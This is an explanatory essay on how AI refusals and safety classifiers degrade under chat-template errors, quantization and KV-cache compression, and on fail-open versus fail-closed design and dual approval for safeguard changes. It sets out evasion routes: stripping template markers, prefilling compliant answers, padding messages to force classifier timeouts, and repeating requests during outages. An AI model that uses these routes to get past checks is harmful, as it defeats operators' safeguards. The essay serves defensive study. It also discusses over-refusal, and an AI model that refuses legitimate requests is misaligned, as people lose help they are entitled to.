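Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on conversations formatted with a chat template, and the model may come to depend on that format. Without the template's markers, a request looks less like a user's message to an assistant and more like text to continue.

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with 520 harmful instructions. The paper assumed an attacker who tampers with the format, but a server with the wrong template would send the model equally malformed text. The table shows how often a separate safety model judged the answers harmful.

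| Model | Correct template | Markers removed | OpenAI's template instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% |
| Mistral | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% |

Removing the chat template's markers weakened refusals more than substituting another company's template, and Mistral gave fewer harmful answers with the substitute than with its own. Perhaps any recognisable conversation format can trigger refusals in some models. But Vicuna did badly either way, so a developer can't assume a wrong template is harmless.

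These rates depend on how answers are judged. Jiang and colleagues also counted every answer that lacked a stock refusal phrase, which put Vicuna's rate without markers at 90.6%, but many of those answers presumably contained nothing harmful.

Newer models have the same weakness to different degrees. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) compares reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, across several template variations. Models that learned safety through PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, lost an average of 17.4 points of their defence when the template varied, while those trained with GRPO, a related method, lost 6.5. A version of the paper's own training method that learns from example answers cut the loss to 3.6 points. Models trained this way still refused about a third of harmless requests in the paper's tests, compared with nearly half for models given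 standard training on examples. Jiang and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they trained a model on malformed prompts, which fixed the weakness but made the model considerably worse at its tasks.

Chat templates can also weaken refusals during training. Developers often make a small model by training it on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that harmless training conversations weaken refusals faster if they include the chat template. The paper suggests that the model has learned to associate refusal with the template's "user" and "assistant" markers, and that training on thousands of helpful answers after those markers overwrites this association. It recommends leaving the template out during distillation and restoring it when people use the model.

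### What rounding does to a model

Quantizing a weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces its possible values from tens of thousands to sixteen. Quantization software usually rounds weights in small groups, often 64 at a time, and gives each group its own scale. If a group's sixteen values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Together, these small errors shift the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, so it can comply with a request that it only narrowly refused before quantization.

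Early results were fairly reassuring. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) scored compressed versions of three 13-billion-parameter models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as privacy, toxicity and fairness. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions mostly matched the originals. At 3 bits, scores fell significantly on several aspects, although ordinary performance held up. Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, did more harm than quantization.

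Later studies tested refusals more directly and found much larger losses in some 4-bit models. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed versions of six models. In nine versions, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality improved or fell by less than 2 points. The largest fall was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a popular 4-bit method. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5 points, so a developer who tested safety only when quality looked doubtful would have approved it. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in medicine. Of the models tested, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best at 4 bits on one set of medical exam questions, but had the largest fall in refusals, 17.8%, on a medical safety test.

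Other studies found that compression often does not weaken refusals. Prasad and Pal found that 4-bit compression with AWQ, another popular method, left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lower for seven of nine models. The rate clearly rose for SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, from 18.5% to 36.0%. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma 7B answered one set of English attack prompts safely 92.9% of the time before compression, and between 92.4% and 93.7% of the time after compression by four different methods. A fifth method made almost all of the model's output invalid, which would be obvious to anyone using it.

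Prasad and Pal also checked whether quantization and temperature together increase compliance by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the two-choice example, cutting the lead to 3 and raising the temperature to 2 adds 16.4 points of compliance, slightly more than the 13.1 points from adding the separate increases. In the experiments, the combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum.

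### Why studies of compressed models disagree

The number of bits explains part of the difference. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* broadly recommends 8-bit GPTQ but advises a separate safety test for every 4-bit model, and none of Kadadekar's 8-bit versions was dangerous. But 8-bit quantization did raise the failure rate in Chen and colleagues' temperature test, where Llama-2-7B-Chat failed 29.8% of the time at full precision, 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits.

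Models quantized to roughly the same number of bits can also differ widely in how often they refuse. In Kadadekar's study, Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format common on personal computers, changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points according to an AI judge, while AWQ changed it by as much as 57 points.

Some quantization methods tune the compressed model on a small calibration dataset, and the content of that dataset can matter more than the rounding. Chen and colleagues used only ten examples when they compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits with the AQLM method. The compressed model answered 18.5% of harmful requests when the examples were harmless conversations and 77.4% when they were harmful. AQLM and two of the other methods they tried also train the model further during compression, and researchers already knew that a little extra training can weaken refusals, so these figures overstate the effect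 of rounding alone.

The measured effect of quantization also depends on the benchmark. *Attestable Audits* (2025) finds toxic language in 2.0%, 2.4% and 2.2% of a model's answers at 2, 4 and 8 bits. Each setting has 500 answers, so these rates differ by only one or two answers. A test for toxic language can also miss weakened refusals, because a model can explain how to build a weapon in polite language.

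Even studies of the same model and compression method can get different results. Kadadekar found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model refused 22.7 percentage points less often after compression with AWQ. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) also compressed Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ but found no significant change. The two studies used different software, prompts and judges, so comparing them doesn't show why their results differ, but Kaya's main experiment offers one explanation.

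Kaya compared three small models with their 4-bit versions and found two shifts in opposite directions. When the experiment supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful continuations 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of attack prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

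To find out whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same, Kaya built altered models of the form

W + a × E

where W is the original weights, E is the rounding error and a is a chosen multiple. Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, and −1 applies the same errors in the opposite direction. Other versions used random errors of the same size. The random errors had almost no effect on average, while the reversed errors pushed both models the other way, although neither of those reversals was statistically significant by itself. Across the multiples tested, compliance changed roughly in proportion to a. So the shift came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, and two 4-bit versions of one model contain different patterns. The evidence covers only three small models, but it makes sense of studies that otherwise seem to contradict each other.

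Llama-3.2-3B already complied 5.8 points less often at half the real rounding error. Its ability to predict ordinary text changed so little that Kaya doubts a standard quality check would detect the difference.

Finally, the choice of judge can change the measured size of an effect. An AI judge found harm in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while Kaya, reading a sample of the same answers, found it in 38.3%. The estimated effect of compression was 6.2 points using the judge's labels and 19.4 using Kaya's, though with a wide margin of error. Much of the gap came from answers that the experiment cut off after 128 tokens. Kaya counted an answer as harmful if it had clearly begun to help, whereas the judge tended to count it only if the harmful content itself appeared. The judge was also a compressed model, with 4-bit precision.

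Studies also differ in whether they count changed verdicts or measure the overall rate. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts but barely changed the overall rate.

### Compressing the cache

An operator can weaken refusals without changing the weights file, for example by having the inference engine quantize the KV cache, which saves a lot of memory in long conversations. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven models and counted how many of their refusals turned into compliance.

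With the cache quantized to 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its refusals, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%. Operators often check such changes with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Qwen's perplexity rose more than a thousandfold at 6 bits, so anyone who checked it would have seen a problem. Mistral's rose by only 3% at 4 bits, so the same check could have missed its lost refusals.

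The team confirmed the effect in the vLLM engine, where Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit cache format and 7.1% with a more precise one. Their measure excludes changes from compliance to refusal, so ordinary instability inflates it a little. But a simulated 8-bit cache with evenly spaced values removed only 0.2% of refusals, so instability can't account for much of the 30.3% loss.

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to where each model stores the information it needs to refuse. The cache stores each token as a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. If all channels share one scale, the channel with the widest range sets the size of the rounding steps. With 4 bits there are 15 steps, so a channel that spans 150 units makes each step 10 units wide. A channel that spans 4 units may then round to a single value and lose its signal. If refusals depend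 on the narrow channels, finer-grained scaling should restore them.

To test this, the team found the layer of the model where compression turned the most refusals into compliance and calculated:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with a separate scale per channel ÷ refusals lost with one shared scale)

A value near 100% means that separate scales prevent almost all the damage. Gemma-2-9B scored 100%, and giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced the share of refusals it lost at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. Qwen scored 54.5%, and the same change barely helped. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced its loss at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%, but used 7% more cache memory. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one GPU, which is little time to check a setting that an operator may apply to every conversation.

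### Restoring refusals after compression

Other repairs work on the weights. Chen and colleagues use the original model to build a set of safety examples, then train the compressed model on them, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this restores safety to about the original model's level and keeps most of the compressed model's usefulness. *Critical Weight Protection* identifies important weights and shields them from compression. Le's *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* proposes moving the compressed weights back towards the patterns associated with safe behaviour. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) instead presents a preventive training method, meant to help refusals survive any kind of later disturbance, including hardware faults.

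Knowing which models need repair is harder. Kadadekar built a quick screen that checks for changes in how a model words its refusals, since damaged models tend to lose their stock opening phrases. It flagged all ten versions in which refusals had fallen sharply with little or no loss of quality, and marked 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. But Kadadekar set the screen's cutoff using those same 45 versions, so it may do worse on new ones. Kaya found nothing that predicts which compressed models will shift, and recommends comparing each one with its original, along with an 8-bit version to show how much the results vary anyway.

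### When one change weakens several safeguards

A single file can carry both a quantized model and its chat template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that the popular GGUF format stores the template beside the weights and that engines load it automatically. If the publisher gets the template wrong, everyone who downloads the file gets the same mistake.

The chat template's markers separate the operator's instructions from the user's words, so losing them could weaken the system prompt as well as the trained refusals. That would be a common-mode failure on every machine with the faulty template file. If only the trained refusals weaken, it is not a common-mode failure, however many machines are affected. Jiang and colleagues report figures only for the refusals.

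On phones and laptops, a model's trained refusals may be the only safeguard. *MOMAT* (2026) notes that quantized models on these devices typically run without a separate safety model or monitoring from a server. Without those protections, weaker refusals lead directly to more harmful answers.

In a data centre, the greater worry is that a company compresses a guard model (a safety classifier that is itself a language model) with the same software as the model it checks, or runs both on an engine with the same cache setting. Suppose each model fails to stop 5% of harmful requests, and compression doubles both rates. The share that gets past both would rise from 0.25% to 1% if the failures are independent, but could reach 10% if compression makes both models miss the same requests.

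There is some indirect evidence that different compression methods cause errors on the same inputs. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on the same texts. Switching methods may therefore leave the errors on the same inputs. But the texts were ordinary web pages, and the study measured prediction errors, not failures to catch harmful content.

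Compression need not weaken a guard model. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a 4-bit guard model that had a higher F1 score than its uncompressed predecessor in English and in five of eight other languages. F1 combines how much harm a classifier catches with how often its alarms are right. Meta had retrained the model on the outputs of a larger guard to recover lost quality, a step that a company might skip to save time. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) tests a different safeguard, which inserts safety reminders into a model's reasoning, and finds that it works about as well on quantized models as on unquantized ones.

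None of these studies measures how many harmful requests get past both a guard and the model it protects when both are compressed in the same way. A developer could measure this with four runs on one set of harmful requests: both models at full precision, only the main model compressed, only the guard compressed, and both compressed. If compressing either model alone doubles the number of requests that get through, compressing both should roughly quadruple it. A larger increase would suggest that the two models now miss the same requests. A person or an uncompressed model should judge the answers, because a judge compressed through the same pipeline could also miss harmful ones.

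## What happens to a request when a safety classifier fails

A classifier weakened by compression still returns a verdict on every request, but one that has crashed or fallen behind may return nothing. The serving stack must then either let the request through, in which case the safeguard fails open, or stop it, in which case the safeguard fails closed. A stop system also fails closed if its own breakdown halts the model's output, as with OpenAI's Control Room.

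In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers, which are reproduced in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), a set of slides for a computer security course. One principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. One reason they give for it is that a broken mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, which someone quickly notices, while a broken mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

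Safety classifiers usually work by exclusion, meaning that the stack releases anything in which they find no harm. Under the 1975 principle, the stack would release an answer only if a classifier had checked it and passed it. Both rules give the same result while the classifier works, so a developer could use the wrong one for years without noticing.

### Timeouts, errors, bad scores and missing checks

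The stack waits a limited time for the classifier's result. MuleSoft, which makes software for managing APIs, sets a default limit of five seconds when its gateway calls Amazon's guardrail service. A timeout does not show whether the classifier is broken or just slow. An error is clearer, because it means either that the classifier could not do the check or that the network could not find a classifier.

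Different kinds of error need separate settings. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes three settings in DefenseClaw, the company's security tool for AI agents, which all use the terms "fail open" and "fail closed". One applies when the tool cannot reach its gateway, another applies when the gateway returns an unusable response, and the third overrides the second for a single session. By default, the tool fails open in both situations. An administrator who changed only one setting might reasonably believe that the tool now failed closed in both, when it would still fail open in one of them.

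A meaningless score is harder to catch because it looks like a valid one. If a damaged classifier gives every request a score of 0.02, the stack receives no error to respond to. Broken arithmetic sometimes produces the value NaN ("not a number"), which under the usual rules of computer arithmetic is neither above nor below any number. A program that blocks requests scoring above 0.5 will therefore let a NaN through, while one that releases only requests scoring 0.5 or less will block it. Both programs treat ordinary scores identically, but only the second follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

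Sometimes the classifier never runs. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway add-on that checks only inputs unless an administrator turns on output checks. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the agent's underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail has no violence check for tool calls, so the platform does not scan those calls for violence, even if the model's own guardrail includes that check. Klymok (2025), a Foundry user, tried to trigger every category of filter on an agent, and none responded.

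Settings for failing closed often do not cover requests that a classifier never checks. The open-source gateway Apache APISIX has one setting for failures of Lakera, an outside screening service, and another for requests that its Lakera add-on cannot check, such as those that bypassed the gateway's AI module. The gateway can skip the check, skip it and log a warning, or reject the request. During Anthropic's eleven-month lapse, the classifiers had not broken down, so a rule to fail closed on errors would have changed nothing. A rule that released answers only after a classifier had passed them might have stopped the contractors' requests on the first day, unless the flag had waived that rule too.

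### Verdicts that arrive after the answer

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. A check that finishes after the user has received the text can only limit the damage. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon Bedrock. The default mode holds each piece of the answer until the guardrail has scanned it. The asynchronous mode sends each piece immediately, scans it in the background, and blocks later pieces if the scan finds a problem.

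Microsoft offers the same choice. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the asynchronous filter flags an offending passage within about 1,000 characters, and the customer's software should then remove what the user has already seen. A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, which is enough for a list of ingredients and quantities, and a user who is saving the stream keeps the text even after it is removed. If the classifier crashes halfway through an answer, failing closed can stop only the part that the stack has not yet sent.

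An operator might accept this because streaming lets users see a response sooner. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a simple test with 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. NVIDIA's default is to send the text first and check it afterwards.

### What current products do by default

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, filters both the prompt and the answer. An April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* still states that if the filtering system is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering". The reply has the usual success code, and the answer ends normally. The only sign that filtering failed is an error in the content_filter_results field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises customers to check for this error.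 Its newer guides to configuring guardrails do not mention what happens when a filter fails.

A program may miss the error by checking the wrong field. A November 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation called the field content_filter_result, without the final "s". In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025), a developer posted a real reply with both fields, where the singular one contained the error and the plural one was empty. A program that followed the current advice would have found no error in the plural field.

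The developer had put a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting on a blocklist. Azure blocked the term in a user's message, but in the posted reply the output filter had not run and the answer contained the term. The answer was harmless because the model had taken the term to mean clapping. A more cautious program would treat an answer as checked only if the reply included an explicit result for each category of harm. This would apply the 1975 rule on the customer's side, but Azure does not include those results in every kind of reply.

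Google also fails open with Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says the platform skips screening and still processes the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error, or does not exist in the region handling the request. The platform does report configuration errors, such as missing permissions. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the AI testing company Promptfoo, warns that a normal answer therefore does not prove that screening ran. Customers have to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from clean results.

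A Model Armor outage could leave a request without either Model Armor's checks or Gemini's built-in safety filters. If a request names its own Model Armor template, Google's platform ignores the built-in filters for that request. Google does not explain whether the platform applies those filters when Model Armor is unreachable.

Other companies' gateways more often fail closed, even when they use the same classifier. LiteLLM, a gateway that lets programs call many models through one interface, can also use Model Armor. LangWatch's gateway runs its own checks on answers, and Mend publishes a guardrail library that developers build into their programs.

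| Product and check | Default when the check fails |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure content filter | Answers unfiltered, with an error in the reply |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor on its own platform | Answers unscreened |
| LiteLLM, Model Armor | Refuses |
| MuleSoft, Amazon's guardrails | Refuses |
| Apache APISIX, Lakera | Refuses |
| LangWatch, output checks | Refuses |
| Cisco, DefenseClaw | Continues |
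| Mend, guardrail library | Continues, and marks the check as failed |

The split may reflect what each company sells. Microsoft and Google sell the model's answers, so if they blocked requests whenever a filter failed, a filter outage would become an outage in their main product. A gateway's customers are often paying for control. But Cisco and Mend sell security tools that still fail open by default, so this can explain only part of the pattern. TrueFoundry, another gateway company, recommends a setting that blocks violations but lets requests through if the guardrail itself fails, as a step between logging only and full enforcement.

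### OpenAI's permissions fault of October 2025

A single fault can make some features fail closed and others fail open. On 2 October 2025, business and education customers of ChatGPT lost several features, while one feature came on in workspaces that had disabled it. OpenAI's own account, *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025), traces both problems to a bulk update of its permission data. The update accidentally applied a very restrictive role to all of these customers' workspaces, which overrode the permissions administrators had set.

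Users lost the coding tool Codex, web search, agent mode and other features. ChatGPT Record, a tool for recording meetings, became available in some workspaces where it had been disabled. OpenAI does not explain why a restrictive role would enable a feature. Perhaps the role had no entry for Record, and the software treated the missing entry as permission.

The fault began at 11:47 a.m. Pacific time, and OpenAI detected it 41 minutes later through internal reports and error alerts. Error alerts are better at catching features that fail closed, because a blocked feature produces errors and an unexpectedly available one usually doesn't. If Record had been the only feature affected, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

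Correcting the permissions did not end the incident, because servers had stored copies of the old ones. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had warned designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of a permission check, because every remembered result must be updated when permissions change. OpenAI cleared the copies with a script and restored everything by 6:19 p.m., about six and a half hours after the incident began. For most users, the interruption lasted a little over two hours.

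No safety classifier was involved, and OpenAI reports no misuse. But a classifier's exemptions may come from the same kind of permission record, and a missing entry could exempt an account by mistake.

### One million requests a day

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, and its classifier is available for 99.9% of them. The service lets the other 1,000 through unchecked if the classifier fails open, and refuses them if it fails closed.

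The availability figure is an assumption, but services of this kind fail routinely. The Next Web (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months, though these covered all of OpenAI's products and many affected only one feature.

Now suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that the classifier misses 5% of harmful requests when it is running. On an ordinary day, it misses about five of the 100 harmful requests. Failing open lets through about one more every ten days. Failing closed would stop that one, but it would also refuse about 10,000 harmless requests over the same ten days. On these numbers, failing open looks like the better choice for most kinds of harm.

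An attacker can exploit rare failures by repeating a request. If timeouts let a random 0.1% of requests through unchecked, someone who sends the same dangerous request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The classifier would flag most of the other attempts, so this should also get the account banned if someone reads the log.

Adding another classifier helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails. The table is based on the assumption that each classifier is available for 99.9% of requests.

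| Where the two classifiers run | Requests a day that lose both checks | Requests a day that lose exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| On the same host, which fails as a whole | 1,000 | 0 |
| On truly independent hosts | 1 | 1,998 |

If both classifiers run on one host and the service fails open, 1,000 requests a day go through with neither check. Separate hosts cut that to about one. But if the service fails closed, refusing requests whenever either check is missing, separate hosts roughly double the refusals, from 1,000 to 1,999. To avoid the extra refusals and still benefit from separate hosts, the service would have to accept one classifier's verdict when the other is down. That is reasonable if both look for the same harm, but if one screens for biological weapons and the other for hate speech, neither can substitute for the other.

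### Why timeouts coincide under heavy load

Separate hosts are not fully independent if they receive the same traffic. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) points out that companies often give classifiers only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the classifier is the first part to fall behind when traffic jumps.

If a classifier can check 100 requests a second and traffic rises to 110, the queue grows by ten requests every second. After 50 seconds, 500 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait five seconds, which is MuleSoft's default limit. The classifier is still working at full speed and giving correct verdicts, but they arrive too late for the stack to use. Unless the classifier drops requests that have already timed out, nearly every new request will time out too.

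Another classifier of the same size would reach its limit at about the same time, even in a different building. Suppose all of each classifier's 1,000 daily timeouts fall in the busiest 1% of traffic, which is 10,000 requests. Each classifier then times out on 10% of those requests. If the timeouts are otherwise unrelated, about 100 requests lose both checks, compared with one if the timeouts were spread evenly over the day.

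Long messages have a similar effect because they slow every classifier. AISIX, another AI gateway, splits long text into chunks and checks them one at a time, with no overall deadline, according to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. If each chunk took 0.3 seconds, a message of 20 chunks would take six seconds. If a stack timed out after five seconds and failed open, an attacker could avoid the check by padding the message.

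Failing closed can prolong an overload because people whose requests are refused tend to try again. The better remedy is to give the classifiers enough capacity. Tianpan.co recommends load testing with the guardrails on and running checks in parallel, so that the user waits only for the slowest one.

### The case for each choice

The best reason to fail open is that refusals can do harm too. A parent whose child has just swallowed a cleaning product may ask a chatbot what to do, and a refusal would delay the answer. The service can reduce that harm by including emergency numbers in the refusal message, but that does little to help a nurse who needs a dose checked. Müller (2025) complained in November that Azure's safety filter was blocking transcripts of psychiatric sessions that licensed clinicians had to document. The filter was working as designed, but if it had failed closed during an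 outage, it would also have blocked the transcripts it normally accepted.

Failing open also leaves a request with some protection if the other layers still work, because the model can still refuse as trained and offline monitoring can review the exchange later. This argument is much weaker if the same fault has also stopped those layers, and the stack usually cannot detect whether it has.

Averages are a poor guide to the most serious harms, because one successful request for help with a biological weapon could outweigh a very large number of refused homework questions. Failing closed also makes the fault visible, since losing the safeguard causes an outage that customers report and engineers have to fix. A classifier that fails open causes the company no immediate loss, so the company can delay repairing it.

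If a classifier that fails closed keeps taking down a popular product, the pressure to restore service will tempt staff to switch it off, and they may forget to switch it back on. So a developer that chooses to fail closed needs a reliable classifier, or at least a fallback less drastic than switching it off.

### Middle courses

A service could fail closed only for high-risk topics. But the classifier normally identifies the topic, so when it fails, the stack needs a cruder signal, such as the product or account the request came from. LangWatch lets customers choose to fail open for individual access keys, and suggests this for low-stakes traffic. A service can also set a different rule for each classifier. For example, the profanity classifier could fail open while the weapons classifier fails closed.

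A word list can further reduce the number of refusals. Suppose it flags 2% of all requests as possibly about biology, including 80% of the harmful ones. Of the 1,000 requests that the classifier fails to check each day, the service would refuse 20 and answer 980, while still stopping most of the harmful ones. An attacker who knew about the list could avoid its words, but would also have to send the request while the classifier was down.

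The same list could serve as a backup filter for everything. A small classifier would do better, and it needs little enough computation to keep up with heavy traffic. It should not share a host, an engine or a configuration store with the main classifier. It should also run all the time on at least a sample of traffic, because a backup that runs only in emergencies may have been broken for months by the time it is needed.

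Another option is to send unchecked requests to a weaker model. It could still tell the parent to call a poison centre, but would lack the knowledge to help much with a weapon. This requires spare capacity, and the weaker model may also refuse less reliably. The trade-off is worthwhile only where the danger comes from the model's knowledge, since even a weak model can write hate speech.

Finally, the stack can hold the answer until the check ends. This suits short delays, which are probably the most common problem. When set to block, Apache APISIX holds a whole streamed answer and scans it once before releasing it. The default modes at Amazon and Microsoft hold one piece at a time, so users see the beginning sooner. Microsoft estimates that each check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is hardly noticeable in a chat. But an agent that makes ten tool calls would need 22 checks if the stack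 checked the user's request, the final answer, and both sides of each call. Together, those checks would add one to two seconds.

The stack can hold an answer for perhaps ten seconds before it has to release it, refuse, or use one of the other fallbacks, and the developer has to choose which. Many developers seem never to have made that choice deliberately. Tianpan.co describes it as a decision that someone made by accident. The surest way to find out what was decided is to disconnect the classifier and test the system.

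## Requiring a second person to approve changes to safeguards

One engineer can often decide alone whether a classifier fails open, what its threshold is, and which accounts are exempt from it. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that no one person or account can complete it alone. Banks do this with large payments, which one clerk enters and another releases.

Ordinary code review resembles separation of duties, but its purpose is to find mistakes. The author often picks the reviewer and can sometimes skip review when a change is urgent. Under separation of duties, the system won't apply the change until a second person approves it, and that person has to be free to say no. If both people report to a manager who wants fewer complaints about blocked requests, the second approval adds little independent judgment.

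Logging changes and reviewing the log later protects less than requiring approval first, because the change takes effect before anyone reviews it. One change can also remove both a safeguard and the record of what that safeguard would have caught, as Anthropic's internal-use flag did.

### The NIST and SLSA rules

The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Under AC-5, its control on separation of duties, an organisation lists the duties it wants to separate and sets account permissions to match. NIST adds that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. At an AI company, whoever grants classifier exemptions should therefore be unable to edit the log of exemptions.

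Under CM-3, the organisation decides which types of configuration change to control, reviews each such change for its effect on security, and keeps records. In an optional stricter version, software notifies the approvers and blocks the change until they agree. CM-5 limits who can make changes. Its optional dual authorisation rule requires two qualified people to approve and carry out a change, and NIST suggests rotating this job among staff to make collusion harder.

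NIST lets each organisation specify parts of these controls, including which components need dual authorisation. A developer could therefore comply fully with CM-5 by listing its servers but not its classifier thresholds.

SLSA's *Source* is more exact about what counts as two people, though it covers only source code. SLSA is a standard for showing how software was produced and who could have tampered with it. At the highest of its four levels, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version of a program's code. Both must be human, and one can be the author of the change. If the author edits the change after approval, the reviewer must review it again. Approval for one branch does not carry over to another, and reviewers must be able to see clearly what the change will produce.

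### Raising one threshold

Suppose a classifier for biological weapons blocks any request that scores above 0.5, and students complain that it blocks their homework questions. A product engineer proposes raising the threshold to 0.8. The person who approves the change should come from the team responsible for preventing misuse, report to a different manager than the engineer, and have no target for reducing refusals.

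The configuration store rejects any new value unless two different people have signed that exact value and the list of products it applies to. If the engineer changes the value from 0.8 to 0.9 after the approver signs, the approver's signature no longer counts. Neither of them can edit this rule or the store's log.

An approver who sees only "0.5 to 0.8" has almost nothing to judge. The company could instead run both settings on a day's traffic and on 1,000 harmful test requests, with results like these invented ones:

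| Measure | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked per day | 500 | 100 |
| Harmful test requests the classifier misses | 50 | 200 |
| Share that also gets past the model's refusals | 0.25% | 1% |

The last row assumes that the model's trained refusals independently miss 5% of harmful requests. The engineer already knows about the homework from hearing the complaints. The approver also needs the other two rows, a sample of the 150 harmful requests that would newly pass, and a list of any other safeguards that read the same setting. Once the new value is live, a synthetic probe can confirm that the classifier still blocks what it should. NIST's CM-4 control also includes checking the affected safeguards after a change.

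Lowering the threshold could require only one person's approval, with a review the next day, so that staff could respond quickly to a new attack. A threshold set far too low would block many harmless requests, but users would soon complain.

#### Emergency access

Suppose a faulty update makes the classifier block every request at 3 a.m., and no second approver answers the phone. The company needs an emergency exception to its approval rule. It could let the on-call engineer raise this one threshold, up to a fixed limit, for one hour. Using this exception should immediately alert the team that handles misuse.

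When the hour ends, the old threshold has to take effect again. If only the engineer's permission expires, the weaker setting stays in force without anyone else's approval. Restoring the old threshold may bring back the outage if the classifier is still broken, but that risk gives everyone a strong reason to find a second approver.

Under SLSA, a company that suspends a control must restart its record of continuous enforcement from a later version of the code, and it cannot count changes made in the gap as protected. A developer could usefully apply the same approach to its records of emergency changes, treating each one as unreviewed until a second person has examined it.

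Emergency permissions are safer if they are the only way for one person to change safeguards without a second person's approval. During a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. The same approach would suit safeguard settings, since employees cannot misuse or accidentally use a permission they have not yet been given.

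### Changes that escape review

Many changes that can weaken a company's safeguards are not code, so one person may be able to make them alone even if the company reviews every line of code.

| Change | How it can escape review | A suitable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | Staff switch it in a web page, without a software release | Two approvals if it affects blocking or logging |
| System prompt | Staff publish the edit directly from a prompt tool | A second approval, based on test conversations |
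| Routing rule | It looks like a decision about capacity or cost | A comparison of the safeguards on the old and new routes |
| Exemption | Staff handle it as an ordinary access request | An expiry date, and an approver from outside the team that wants it |
| The review rule | An administrator can edit it alone | Approval from someone who is not an administrator |

When a company opens an internal tool to outsiders and they inherit an exemption, no setting changes, so the configuration store has nothing to send for approval. Opening a platform to a new group of users should therefore count as a change to its safeguards.

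The review rule needs the most protection, because an administrator who can edit it could suspend it, make a change, and then restore it. SLSA defines administrators as people who can alter security policies and a project's history. It recommends that deleting history require an administrator and at least one other trusted person, and a developer could apply the same requirement to changes to the review rule. NIST's catalogue also has an option for software that raises an alert or halts part of the system when somebody changes the approved configuration without authorisation.

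### When the second person doesn't help

A written approval rule is not enough unless the live system enforces it. At xAI, someone got round the review process and edited Grok's prompt. Even a rule that nobody can bypass depends on the approver's attention and judgement.

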